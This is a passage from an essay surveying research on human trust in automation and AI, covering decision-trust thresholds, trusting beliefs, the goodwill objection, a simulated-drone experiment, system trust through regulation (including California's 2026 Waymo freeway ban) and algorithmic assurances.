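where *F* is the share of capital, *G* is now the gain per dollar staked, and a higher *λ* means a more cautious agent. With *λ* at 10,000, the value they plot, an agent that sees a 90% chance of winning 2,000 times its stake would risk up to 59% of its capital. If the prize were 1,000 times the stake, it would risk up to 35%. The same agent would put less than a hundredth of 1% of its capital into a bet with a 99.9% chance of doubling its money, which is absurdly timid. Jøsang and Lo Presti offer the formula only as an illustration, and stress that attitudes to risk differ from person to person.

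For any given gain and stake, the rule gives a cut-off probability, and they define the degree of decision trust by how far the agent's estimate is from it. They divide this distance by the cut-off if the estimate is below it, and by the distance from the cut-off to 1 if the estimate is above it. The result runs from −1 (certain failure) through 0 (undecided) to 1 (certain success). If we use the shopkeeper's risk-neutral thresholds as cut-offs, her decision trust in the translation program is about −0.06 for the leaflet and 0.7 for the sign. So she is nearly undecided about the leaflet, and a slightly better program would change her mind, which a yes-or-no measure would not show.

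Marsh also uses a threshold, but with different inputs. In his model, an agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds a "cooperation threshold". Situational trust is the product of the utility of the situation, its importance to the agent, and the agent's estimate of its general trust in the other party. The threshold is the perceived risk divided by the other party's perceived competence, then multiplied by importance. Importance therefore cancels out and doesn't affect whether an agent that follows these formulas is willing to depend. Marsh asks whether he would let his brother fly the plane if everyone else on board were incapacitated. He surely would, but raising the importance of the situation cannot produce that answer. The emergency has to enter the model as a change in utility or risk, for instance by counting it as riskier to leave the controls alone.

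### What a threshold leaves out

If trust comes down to a probability, a gain and a loss, the word may be unnecessary. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that economists should avoid it. He thought reliability, utility and risk are enough to describe commercial dealings, and that "trust" is useful only for personal relationships such as love, where people do not always monitor each other and tend to forgive failures. Jøsang replies that research on trust has practical value because it produces systems for collecting and sharing information about who is reliable. This is a good defence of the research, but it does not really answer Williamson, who could call the same systems reliability systems. Jøsang and Lo Presti even concede that treating *p* as a measure of trust is, strictly speaking, "an abuse of language".

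The calculation captures only part of the definition. McKnight and Chervany's definition also includes a feeling of relative security, which the inequality leaves out. Some philosophical views depart further from calculation. *Risk and Trust* (2012), a survey of these views, traces the idea that trust is a kind of risk assessment back to Thomas Hobbes and treats it as one of three families. Another family presents trust as an alternative to risk assessment, and the third regards it as a moral attitude.

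The feeling helps a person go beyond her evidence, which can never show for certain what another party will do. Two shopkeepers might both estimate the program's chance of success at 0.95, above the threshold of 0.9, and use it for the leaflet, but only one might feel secure while waiting for the printer to deliver. By the 1996 definition, only she has a trusting intention, although the calculation gives the same result for both.

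The person at the window is a harder case, because Jøsang uses her to illustrate trust and his definition still includes relative security. If "relative" means compared with the alternatives, she may feel more secure on the rope than in the smoke. But she is presumably terrified of climbing down a frayed rope, so on McKnight and Chervany's account she is willing to rely on it but does not trust it. The problem is greater when the trustor is software. Jøsang and Lo Presti allow the deciding agent to be a program, and an ordinary trading program can compare a probability with a threshold but has no feeling of security.

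The inequality also does not depend on how good the estimate is. A shopkeeper who has checked a thousand of the program's translations and found 950 of them correct has the same *p* as one who has guessed 0.95. For a single decision, a risk-neutral agent should treat the two estimates alike. Most people would not, and the shopkeeper who guessed would often be sensible to test the program on a few sentences first.

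Researchers can measure the feeling of security, at least in people, by asking about it separately. McKnight and Chervany suggest having people rate their willingness to depend, then rate on a second scale how secure they feel about it. The person at the window would score high on the first scale and low on the second. If researchers asked only whether she was prepared to use the rope, they would record her as trusting it completely.

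## Beliefs about the trusted party and the general disposition to trust

The shopkeeper summed up the translation program in one number, her estimate of its chance of success. Trusting beliefs are more detailed, because someone can let us down in several ways. McKnight and Chervany distinguish four:

- Competence: the other party has the ability to do what the trustor needs.
- Benevolence: it cares about her welfare, and so is motivated to act in her interest.
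- Honesty: it makes agreements in good faith, tells the truth and keeps its promises.
- Predictability: its actions are consistent enough for her to forecast them.

Competence, benevolence, honesty and predictability together describe what it means to be able and willing to act in someone's interest. Competence is the ability to do so, and benevolence is the willingness. An honest party proves its willingness by making promises and keeping them, and a predictable party's ability and willingness do not change over time.

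### Where the four beliefs come from

McKnight and Chervany first noticed the four clusters in 1995, when they reviewed 79 articles and books. Of the sixty works covered in their 1996 paper, thirty defined trust partly by some attribute of the trusted party. These thirty named an average of 2.7 attributes each, for a total of 80 entries. McKnight and Chervany compared each entry with their existing categories and added a new one whenever none fitted. They then placed most of the resulting sixteen categories under the four beliefs.

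| Belief | Entries | Attributes placed under it |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 34 | Caring or concern (14), goodwill (10), goodness or morality (6), responsiveness (4) |
| Honesty | 19 | Honesty (7), reliability (6), dependability (5), credibility (1) |
| Competence | 16 | Competence (10), expertness (3), dynamism (3) |
| Predictability | 6 | Predictability (6) |
| None of the four | 5 | Openness (2), carefulness (2), personal attraction (1) |

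The four beliefs cover 75 of the 80 entries, or 93.8%. This coverage is less impressive because the headings are broad and McKnight and Chervany decided what went under each. They put reliability and dependability under honesty, which makes sense for a person who keeps her promises, but for a machine both words are closer to predictability. Moving those 11 entries would raise the count for predictability from 6 to 17 and cut honesty from 19 to 8, without changing the total. The total therefore suggests that little is missing from the list, but it can't show whether the boundaries between the beliefs are in the right places.

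Better support comes from researchers who arrived at similar lists independently. Mayer and colleagues reduced the factors in 23 works to ability, benevolence and integrity. John Gabarro studied how new company presidents and their subordinates came to trust each other, and let people describe trust in their own words. They emphasised integrity, then motives, then consistency and competence, and also mentioned openness and discretion. Mayer and colleagues kept predictability separate from trust, which seems sensible, since a colleague who is late every day is predictable, but that alone is no reason to depend on them.

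Which belief matters most depends on the situation. A patient mainly needs her doctor to be competent, and may not mind whether he helps her out of kindness or for money. But if he earns more from one treatment than another, she has reason to care about his motives. A child normally relies on a parent's benevolence, but a child who is failing mathematics may care just as much whether the parent can do algebra.

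It is less clear how the beliefs combine. The management researcher Aneil Mishra proposed in 1996 that they multiply, so that a low score on any one makes overall trust low. Suppose a client rates a financial adviser 0.9 for competence and 0.1 for benevolence. The average is 0.5, but the product is only 0.09. The product seems closer to how a sensible client would feel, because a skilled adviser who does not care about her can do more damage than a clumsy one.

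### Versions for machines

An autopilot cannot care about its passengers or make them a promise, so researchers had to adapt these beliefs for machines. Lee and See replaced Mayer's ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose, which Lee and Neville Moray had used in 1992.

Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably and predictably it has done it so far. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. The driver from earlier sections might know that her lane-keeping system has kept the car in its lane all month (performance), that it finds the lane by looking for painted lines (process), and that its makers meant it as a backup for an attentive driver (purpose). She would need to know the process to expect that the system might fail when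 snow covers the lines.

People also infer one kind of information from another. A driver who knows how the system finds the lane can estimate how it will perform on a road she has never used, and one who has only watched it perform may guess at how it works. Lee and See think that trust based on several kinds of information can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile. For example, a driver who has only seen the system steer well for a month has little basis for predicting what it will do once the road markings disappear.

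Bonnie Muir, who did much of the early research on trust in automation, expected these bases to develop in a fixed order. Studies of couples suggested that people first find a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in them. But Muir and Moray found nearly the opposite with machines. Their operators relied first on faith, then on dependability, and then on predictability. The operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen it do much. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available and does not develop in fixed stages.

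In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) proposed another set of beliefs by which users judge software: its functionality (whether it has the features they need), reliability (whether it consistently works properly) and helpfulness (whether it provides adequate help). They asked 148 students on systems development courses to rate Oracle Developer, a set of database tools, on statements such as "Oracle Developer has the features required for my task".

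Answers within each of the study's eight scales were very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and normally runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.91 and 0.97 for all of them. But this does not show that the scales measure different things. Students rate whether the software is "extremely dependable" on the reliability scale, and whether they can "count on" it for an important task on the trusting intention scale. Few students would agree with one and reject the other, although one is supposed to be a belief and the other a willingness. In *Trust in a specific technology*, McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) tested whether the measures could be told apart and whether they related to other variables as the theory predicts, and presented them as validated.

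| Belief about a person | Lee and See | McKnight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Performance | Functionality |
| Predictability | Performance | Reliability |
| Honesty | Process | Reliability, in part |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Helpfulness |

Only the top half of the table translates well. Lee and See link process to integrity because both concern the principles behind what someone or something does, but an algorithm can suit its task without being honest. Helpfulness is an even weaker substitute for benevolence, since the questionnaire items are about online help. A lane-keeping system lacks such help, and a program with excellent help may still sell its users' data.

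Many researchers ask about a machine's benevolence and integrity anyway. Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015), in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, call such beliefs "human-like" and the functionality set "system-like", and observe that both influence the outcomes researchers care about. An earlier conference paper, *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011), also found that both seem to work, but that it was unclear when to use which. The human-like beliefs presumably suit systems that resemble people. A chatbot's output consists mostly of statements that could be honest or dishonest, whereas an autopilot makes few such statements.

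### The argument from goodwill

Neither scheme has a true counterpart to benevolence, the belief that came up most often in research on people. The philosophers who reserve trust for parties capable of goodwill would say that this is because nobody can trust a machine at all. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Daniel Howe wrote in 2000 that "people trust people, not technology", a remark that McKnight and colleagues quote in order to dispute it. We can set out the argument in four steps:

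1. Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, and not only on their ability to do something.
2. Only something with a will of its own, which could choose to treat us well or badly, can have goodwill.
3. Machines have no such will.
4. Therefore people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing three kinds of theory. Affective theories require the trusted party to have emotions, and normative theories require that we can hold it responsible for what it does. AI meets neither requirement. It does satisfy rational theories, which treat trust as a judgement about how the other party will perform, but Ryan considers this a form of reliance, not trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* similarly argues that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that their use could therefore harm relationships of trust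 in clinical practice.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 1. If we accept that step, a definition such as Lee and See's is not a definition of trust, however well it explains what operators do. There are three main replies.

#### The designer's intention

One reply is that the goodwill belongs to the people who design and run the machine. Lee and See accept that automation lacks intentions, but point out that it has a purpose and so embodies its designers' intentions. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, accordingly describe judgements of purpose as a proxy for judgements of the designer. Li and colleagues, in *Ruminations on Technology Trust*, give the example of someone withdrawing money from a cash machine. She has only the machine in front of her to trust, but she may also need some faith in the people who developed it and those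 who operate it.

This gives users something real to have beliefs about, but it concedes a good deal to the objection, since the goodwill belongs to the bank and its engineers. A machine can also serve its designers' purpose very well while harming its user, as a slot machine can when a gambler uses it exactly as its makers intended. If purpose is to stand in for benevolence, users need to know both what the designers' aims are and whether those aims are good for them.

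#### Goodwill that people only imagine

Step 1 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the trusted party must have goodwill, or that the trustor must believe it does. The first reading is implausible, because people trust swindlers, who have none. On the second reading, someone who mistakenly believes that a machine wishes her well can trust it. Lee and See think that people may attribute motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech.

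How far people do this is uncertain. Lee and See describe a brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation activated one brain region whether the partner was a person or a cooperative computer, but it activated another only when the partner was a person. The players therefore responded somewhat differently to the computer than to a person, although we cannot infer from brain activity what they believed about the computer's motives.

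This reply would not reassure Ryan. One of Ryan's worries is that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to treat machines as human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them. This worry doesn't depend on how trust is defined, but it applies less to authors who use purpose as a proxy for the designer, because they direct attention to the people responsible.

#### Competence may be enough

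McKnight and colleagues reject step 1 outright. They argue that a patient who needs brain surgery trusts the surgeon mainly for skill, because almost every surgeon will try to operate well but not all of them can. If trust in a surgeon can rest on competence, so can trust in a machine. Like Everett and colleagues, they also appeal to ordinary language, in which a pilot can say she trusts the radar.

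The surgeon is not quite the example they need. The patient seldom thinks about a surgeon's goodwill because she takes it for granted, and she would surely refuse a brilliant surgeon who hated her. Goodwill matters here because a skilled person could choose to use that skill to harm her. A photocopier cannot make that choice, so its user needs no belief about its goodwill.

The photocopier's lack of choice is a better defence of trust in simple machines than the comparison with a surgeon. It also fits the results of *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), which reports two experiments with a simulated process plant. Operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

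The defence weakens when a machine chooses between aims. A passenger may think a driverless car is fully able to handle traffic and still worry that it will compromise safety to get her there sooner. Her worry is not about competence, and it would make sense even if she were certain the car had no feelings about her.

### An experiment on capability and intention

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Yaqi Xie and colleagues tested whether people form separate beliefs of this kind. They recruited 400 people online to play a game with a simulated drone. Half thought they were playing with a robot and half with another person, but all of them played with software.

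The drone searched for targets at one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. Players could let the drone choose the location or give up three points to choose it themselves. Each player had one of four versions of the drone, which was either capable or incapable and either cautious or risk-seeking. The capable drone succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The incapable drone succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms.

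"Intention" here meant this attitude to risk. The drone chose the location with the higher expected utility, where the utility of an outcome *o* was

*U*(*o*) = (1 − e^(−*αo*)) / *α*

with *α* at 0.8 for the cautious drone and −0.2 for the risk-seeking one. Suppose a capable drone can go for five targets in clear weather or seven in a thunderstorm, and each target is worth one point. The storm offers fewer targets on average (0.66 × 7, or about 4.6). The cautious drone values the two options at about 1.23 and 0.82 and picks the clear sky. The risk-seeking drone values them at about 8.6 and 10.1 and flies into the storm.

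After five rounds, players who thought they had a robot partner could tell the versions apart fairly well. They rated the capable drones at 52 out of 100 for capability and the incapable ones at 29, and the risk-seeking drones at 66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones at 42. Depending on the version, 53% to 70% of them later picked the right description out of four. But some players mistook caution for skill. Among players who thought they had a human partner, 53% of those with the incapable, cautious version described it as highly capable and conservative, perhaps because it avoided missions it would have failed.

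The players then moved on to mapping, which needed the same capability but posed a different choice, and to firefighting, which needed a new capability but posed a similar choice about risk. They saw no results for either task. From searching to mapping, ratings changed on average by 14 points for capability and 22 for risk-taking. From searching to firefighting, they changed by 17 and 16 points, respectively. Players therefore seem to have carried each belief over to the task where it was more relevant, though the difference for capability was small.

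Beliefs about the drone's capability and risk-taking were both related to players' trust ratings and their decisions to delegate. A drone rated 10 points higher for capability scored about 4 points higher for trust, and one rated 10 points higher for risk-taking scored about 2 points higher. Players tended to hand over control to a drone whose risk-taking matched their own preference. Ten extra points for risk-taking went with about 16% lower odds of delegating among players who preferred the safer option, and about 24% higher odds among those who preferred the riskier one.

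The experiment is good evidence that people consider more than a machine's competence, but not that they believe it has goodwill. A drone's formula for weighing risks can match a player's preferences without the drone caring about her. Trust in machines may resemble trust in people because both depend on shared aims, which is close to what Lee and See mean by purpose. The same people also gave the ratings and made the decisions at the same time, so the experiment cannot show that their beliefs caused their decisions.

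Players who thought they had a human partner reported trusting their partner more and seeing it as more similar to themselves, but they were not significantly more likely to delegate. In this early study, the drone had three simple tasks and never explained itself, so the results provide little evidence about how people judge the aims of an AI system that talks to them.

### Belief in people and trusting stance

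Some players would have been more willing than others to delegate before they had seen the drone do anything. McKnight and Chervany give the example of an employee who was asked whether he trusted his new boss and answered that he generally trusts new people, at work and elsewhere. This is dispositional trust, and it can have two sources.

The general disposition to trust includes belief in people and a trusting stance. Belief in people is the assumption that others are generally trustworthy. Someone who assumes this will expect a new boss to be honest and competent, and these trusting beliefs affect their willingness to depend on the boss. A trusting stance is the view that one gets better results by trusting people, whether they are good or bad. It affects willingness directly, without changing beliefs about the boss.

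McKnight and colleagues adapted both for machines. Faith in general technology is the assumption that technologies usually work, measured with statements such as "A large majority of technologies are excellent". People with a trusting stance towards technology give a new product the benefit of the doubt until it lets them down. Suppose two people install a new translation app. One thinks most software is good. The other thinks most of it is shoddy, but has found that she gets more done by trying things and dropping the ones that fail. They may be equally willing to use the app, but a report on how often software fails should put off only the first.

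The 2009 model blurs this difference by having both faith and stance influence beliefs about the specific product. The simpler 1996 version seems clearer. Research on trust between people gives some support for a direct route. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues, which found that a person's propensity to trust and her view of the other party's trustworthiness are correlated, but each has its own effect on trust.

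### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir placed disposition in a wider model of trust in automation in 2015. As McGrath and colleagues describe it, the model has three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's fairly stable tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or context. Age, gender, culture and personality all influence it.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risk, and on passing states of the person, such as mood, self-confidence and attention.
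- Learned trust comes from experience of how the system performs. Its appearance and manner of communicating matter only if they change how well people think it performs.

The driver may be wary of gadgets in general, be more willing to accept help when she is tired, and have disliked the steering since it tugged her towards a lorry. A researcher who asks her once how much she trusts the car will get one answer that mixes all three. To separate them, the researcher would have to ask her about automation before she drives the car, and again in different conditions and after more experience.

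The meanings of these terms vary between papers. Marsh uses "situational trust" differently, and Xie and colleagues treat "situational or learned trust" as a single category. Hoff and Bashir's dispositional trust is narrower than McKnight and Chervany's because it concerns only automation, and someone who is wary of strangers may still be comfortable with autopilots.

### What is known about the propensity to trust machines

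Researchers have reasonably good measures of people's general tendency to trust others. Lee and See report that scores on the psychologist Julian Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale correlated at 0.56 with scores from the same people seven months later, which suggests a moderately stable trait. The trait seems distinct from gullibility, since in the studies they review, people who trusted more were no easier to fool and predicted other people's trustworthiness better than those who trusted less.

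Something similar may be true of machines. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire about complacency towards automation and then had them monitor an automated system for failures. When the system's reliability was constant, the complacent people detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that people with high trust may be better at adjusting it to what the automation can do. They present this as an idea to investigate, and one result is weak evidence for it.

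Evidence is mixed on how much people's characteristics affect their trust in machines. McGrath and colleagues describe a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which found that the robot's characteristics had the most influence on trust in robots and the human's had minimal influence. A 2021 meta-analysis of trust in AI by Kaplan and colleagues found that human characteristics, including expertise, culture and gender, did predict trust, though the technology's performance and reliability also played a large role. Differences between people may matter more for trust in AI because AI systems are more complex than robots and have less clearly defined roles. But expertise and gender do not measure a person's general tendency to trust, so the 2021 result does not show that this tendency has much effect.

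Disposition should matter most at the start, when people know little about a system and have to rely on general expectations. Lee and See explain how it could still have lasting effects. Suppose two operators differ slightly in their readiness to trust a new controller, and only one of them switches it on. She sees it work and comes to trust it more. Her colleague keeps running the plant by hand and never sees the evidence that might have changed his mind. After a year, their trust in the controller may differ greatly.

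## System trust and the situational decision to trust

McKnight and Chervany use the term "system trust" for a person's belief that impersonal structures allow her to expect a good outcome. "System" here means the arrangements around a machine, such as laws and inspections, although engineers also call almost every machine a system. For example, a nervous operator who has never seen a controller work may still switch it on because she knows that an engineer has to test every controller before the plant can use it. Her reason doesn't depend on a general readiness to trust machines or on any knowledge of this one.

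These structures are of two kinds. Structural assurances are safeguards such as regulations, guarantees and contracts. Situational normality is the appearance that everything is in proper order, with the people involved in their usual roles. A hotel guest who takes the lift may believe in both, because she assumes that the law requires inspections and the lift looks and sounds like every other lift she has used. But someone who installs a free app may find it ordinary without knowing whether any law covers what it does. And if the lift shudders between floors, the guest may feel uneasy even though she can see an inspection certificate on the wall.

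Some sociologists had located this kind of trust in the structures themselves. Susan Shapiro, for example, wrote of trust as a function of assurances such as banking regulations. McKnight and Chervany redefined it as a person's belief, so that it would fit with their other constructs. On their account, the inspection law and the certificate are not themselves trust, and the guest may believe in inspections that the city stopped years ago or worry about a lift that an engineer checked this morning. Only the inspections make anyone safer, but a city that wants people to trust its lifts has to both inspect them and tell people that it does.

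In the 1996 model, system trust makes people more willing to depend on a trustee without changing their beliefs about it. This seems too strict for machines. A guest who thinks that inspectors test every lift will probably conclude that this lift is sound, which is a trusting belief. In *Trust in E-Commerce Vendors*, McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar proposed that system trust, which they called institution-based trust, affects willingness to depend both directly and through beliefs about the vendor.

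They also expected the role of institution-based trust to change with experience. Before a shopper has used a website, legal protections, the vendor's reputation and third-party seals of approval can all influence her directly. Once she has used it, she should rely on what she has learned about the vendor, and reputation and seals should stop mattering. Institution-based trust should then affect her willingness only through her beliefs about the vendor. They planned to test this on about 600 students, who would imagine having a broken air conditioner and an unhelpful landlord, and then visit a legal advice website with or without seals. The prediction is plausible, but the paper describes only the plan and gives no results.

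### The Challenger launch criteria

McKnight and Chervany illustrate structural assurance with the Challenger disaster. In January 1986 the space shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board, because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The day before the launch, a NASA manager named Mulloy objected to adding cold weather to the Launch Commit Criteria, NASA's list of conditions for going ahead. He pointed out that the existing criteria had always worked, and the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, whose 1988 account McKnight and Chervany use, wrote that Mulloy spoke "as if he had come to trust the Launch Commit Criteria".

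The criteria were a real safeguard, and Mulloy had some grounds for believing in them. But 24 successes are weaker evidence than they may seem, because even if every launch had had a one in ten chance of failing, the probability of 24 successes in a row would have been about 8% (0.9^24). None of those launches was in such cold weather, so they were a poor guide to whether the criteria needed a temperature rule.

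Starbuck and Milliken thought that successful organisations generally become confident in their procedures and trust them to reveal developing problems. A procedure can reveal only the problems its designers thought to include. The case's one weakness as evidence about system trust is that we have to infer Mulloy's belief from an argument he made in a dispute, and a manager who simply wanted to launch on time might have made the same argument.

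### A rule for one kind of situation

Suppose a pilot decides to obey every collision alert, whichever aircraft she is flying and whoever made the equipment. She makes this situational decision to trust regardless of what she believes about the equipment, because she expects the benefits to outweigh the possible harm.

Such a rule can make sense even for a pilot with a low opinion of the equipment. Jøsang and Lo Presti use the threshold *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *L* is the possible loss and *G* the possible gain. Suppose a needless climb is a loss of 1 unit and avoiding a collision is a gain of 10,000. The pilot should obey if the chance that an alert is genuine is above 1/10,001, so the rule would be worth following even if almost every alert were false. It also saves her from judging each alert in the few seconds available. But this calculation assumes that a wrong alert only wastes a climb.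 If every wrong alert sent her into another aircraft, the loss would be as large as the gain, and the threshold would rise to one half.

The pilot and the hotel guest depend on machines for different reasons. The guest believes in safeguards, and would take the stairs if she learned that the lift inspectors were accepting bribes. Similar news about the people who certify collision equipment need not change the pilot's rule, as long as enough alerts are genuine and the false ones are harmless.

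A person with a trusting stance gives machines in general the benefit of the doubt, so she follows her satnav's detours, lets her thermostat set its own schedule and accepts her phone's suggested replies. A pilot, by contrast, may obey every collision alert but ignore every satnav.

Real cases are often mixed. If the pilot's airline orders her to obey alerts, her behaviour is partly compliance. If she adopted the rule because she thinks regulators test the equipment, the rule depends on system trust. Her decision to follow the rule is purely situational only if she would keep it with neither the order nor the belief.

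McKnight and Chervany advise managers that they should normally begin each new working relationship cautiously, by choosing to "trust until". A manager would take small risks with a new employee and check the results before taking larger ones. A software company could do the same with coding assistants, letting any new one correct typing errors in the documentation before deciding whether to let it change the program.

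### Getting into a driverless taxi

A visitor to San Francisco who orders her first driverless taxi probably doesn't know how it detects pedestrians. She may get in because she assumes that somebody has checked the car. In California, two agencies share that job, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for such cars to use public roads if it is satisfied that they do not pose an unreasonable risk. The Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides. To charge for rides with no driver in the car, the company needs the DMV permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan covering matters such as how riders identify the right car and contact the company during a trip.

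There are other safeguards. The California DMV requires manufacturers to show, with insurance, a bond or self-insurance, that they could pay damages if their cars hurt someone. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech.

Few riders know these details, and system trust does not require them to. A vague belief that the state would not allow a dangerous car on the road is enough. But riders with only a vague belief can overestimate what a safeguard does. Insurance, for example, pays for injuries, and prevents them only to the extent that the cost makes companies careful.

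The Commission's approval also covers less than it seems to. In August 2026 its staff approved an updated safety plan from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, so that it could serve more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco the previous December. Staff answered that they could consider only whether the plan met the Commission's requirements, and that safe driving was a matter for the DMV. A rider who read that officials had approved Waymo's safety plan might well think they had judged how safely its cars drive.

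The ride also seems ordinary. Waymo told CBS News that it provided more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. The visitor will have seen other people getting in and out of the cars, and she knows from years of taking taxis what a passenger does. The empty driver's seat may unsettle her on the first ride, but by the twentieth she probably won't look up from her phone, even if the car's ability hasn't changed.

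Another rider may have neither belief. He works nights and takes whatever car the app sends, with or without a driver, because he would rather not wait for a bus at two in the morning. He has made a situational decision to trust if he feels reasonably comfortable about this, but he is merely relying on the car if he is anxious throughout every journey.

Barrett-Taylor and Byrne, in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, would say that a rider trusts the people responsible for the car, much as a parachutist trusts those who made, maintain and packed her parachute. This is a sensible description of many riders, but it is not quite system trust, which is trust in impersonal structures. A parachutist would show system trust if she thought the packer careless but still jumped because the club's rules require a second person to check every pack.

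### The freeway bar

In November 2026, California publicly changed one of Waymo's safeguards. The company had paused freeway rides in May after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and had begun to resume them by late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

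*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and announced the ban on 17 November. The ban applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they may return.

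Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, and kept its cars running on city streets everywhere. The company claims its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This claim is compatible with the DMV's finding, since a car can be safer than a person on average and still repeat one dangerous mistake.

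People can keep believing in a safeguard after it has changed. Between 11 and 17 November the permit was different, but most riders had no way of knowing. Meanwhile, a video of the Interstate 280 incident was circulating widely, so some riders may have stopped seeing the rides as normal before they heard of any new restriction. Permission to operate is also a judgement that officials can revise. A rider who took the return to the freeways in July as proof that Waymo had solved its problem with construction zones was mistaken.

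These reports do not measure riders' beliefs, so they cannot show whether riders came to trust Waymo less. Even the direction of any change is hard to guess. Some riders may decide that the permit had never been worth much, since cars kept driving into closures under it, while others may be reassured to learn that the DMV is watching and will step in. Trip numbers would not settle the matter, because the order stopped driverless freeway trips in California, and some people may have given up on Waymo only because the journey to the airport now takes too long.

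Waymo carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas but had offered freeway rides in only five. A better test would study riders in the other ten, who lost no routes. If they became less willing to ride after the announcement, longer journeys could not be the reason. Researchers would need ratings from before the announcement, and would need to ask separately about the permit and the car, because the DMV's statement was also news about how the cars drive. If McKnight and colleagues' prediction about websites also holds for taxis, the announcement should have affected people who had never taken a Waymo more than it affected regular riders.

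### Assurances from the machine itself

A permit comes from outside the car, but the car itself can also give passengers reasons for confidence or doubt, for example by slowing down near road workers. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) discusses algorithmic assurances, which are parts of a machine's programming that designers include to adjust users' trust. An assurance can raise or lower trust, and sometimes it should lower it. The title is a kind of warning, because it quotes HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which says this after killing most of the crew.

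Israelsen and Ahmed sort these assurances by how much the machine's performance depends on them. Integral assurances, at one end, are part of how the machine performs its task. In one example, a vehicle estimates its risk of a collision, and how uncertain that estimate is, and goes slowly when the risk is high. The passenger can see its caution, and the vehicle would drive differently without this feature. Supplemental assurances, at the other end, leave performance unchanged. In the paper's main example, an unmanned vehicle leads a convoy away from a pursuer while a human supervises from a distance. A report of the vehicle's chance of escaping would be supplemental if the vehicle took the same route without reporting it. Israelsen and Ahmed think supplemental assurances are typically weaker because their effect depends on how people interpret them.

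They focus on assurances that affect beliefs about competence, predictability and situational normality. They leave out structural assurance, presumably because a machine cannot pass a law or pay damages.

An algorithmic assurance can be much quicker and more specific than an institutional one. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit six days after the incident on Route 101, whereas a car could alert its passenger to a problem at the next junction. But the assurance misses whatever the machine misses. If a car does not recognise that a lane is closed, its screen will presumably show an open road, and its smooth driving will reassure the passenger even as it enters the construction zone. The DMV could see the pattern because it did not depend on the cars to report their own mistakes. The company also designs the assurance and earns money when people ride, so it has a financial reason to make the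 car seem safe that regulators, despite their own failings, do not have.

Some evidence about machines belongs partly to both kinds. Engineers can produce formal proofs that a system meets its specification, usually for a certifying body. Israelsen and Ahmed call such evidence "hard assurances" and assurances meant to influence users "soft assurances". Network engineers, who check machines with certificates and attestation, instead use "hard" and "soft" for kinds of trust. Users seldom see the proofs, though a permit that rests on them may support their system trust. Designers can also make the proofs visible to users. Raman and colleagues developed a method for giving a robot its task in structured everyday language. If the instructions are consistent, the software builds a controller that is guaranteed to follow them. If not, the robot explains which ones it cannot carry out.

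Like permits, these assurances are not trust, and a designer cannot assume that they will change what people do. Israelsen and Ahmed want designers to aim for appropriate use of the machine rather than a particular level of trust. One of their reasons is a finding by Dzindolet and colleagues that feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust, but their behaviour did not reflect it.

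## How closely stated trust matches actual reliance on machines

Dzindolet and colleagues could see this gap because they looked at both what people reported and what they did. Many studies look only at the reports. According to *Trust in Management Information Systems (MIS)*, a theoretical paper on software that collects and analyses a company's data, researchers have often treated a stated intention to use a system as if it were actual use. Its examples include McKnight and colleagues' 2011 study, which interpreted an effect on people's intentions as an effect on their behaviour. Psychologists call the difference between what people intend and what they do the intention–behaviour gap. A driver may fully intend to try automatic parking and never do it, so her intention only partly predicts her behaviour.

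### What researchers ask

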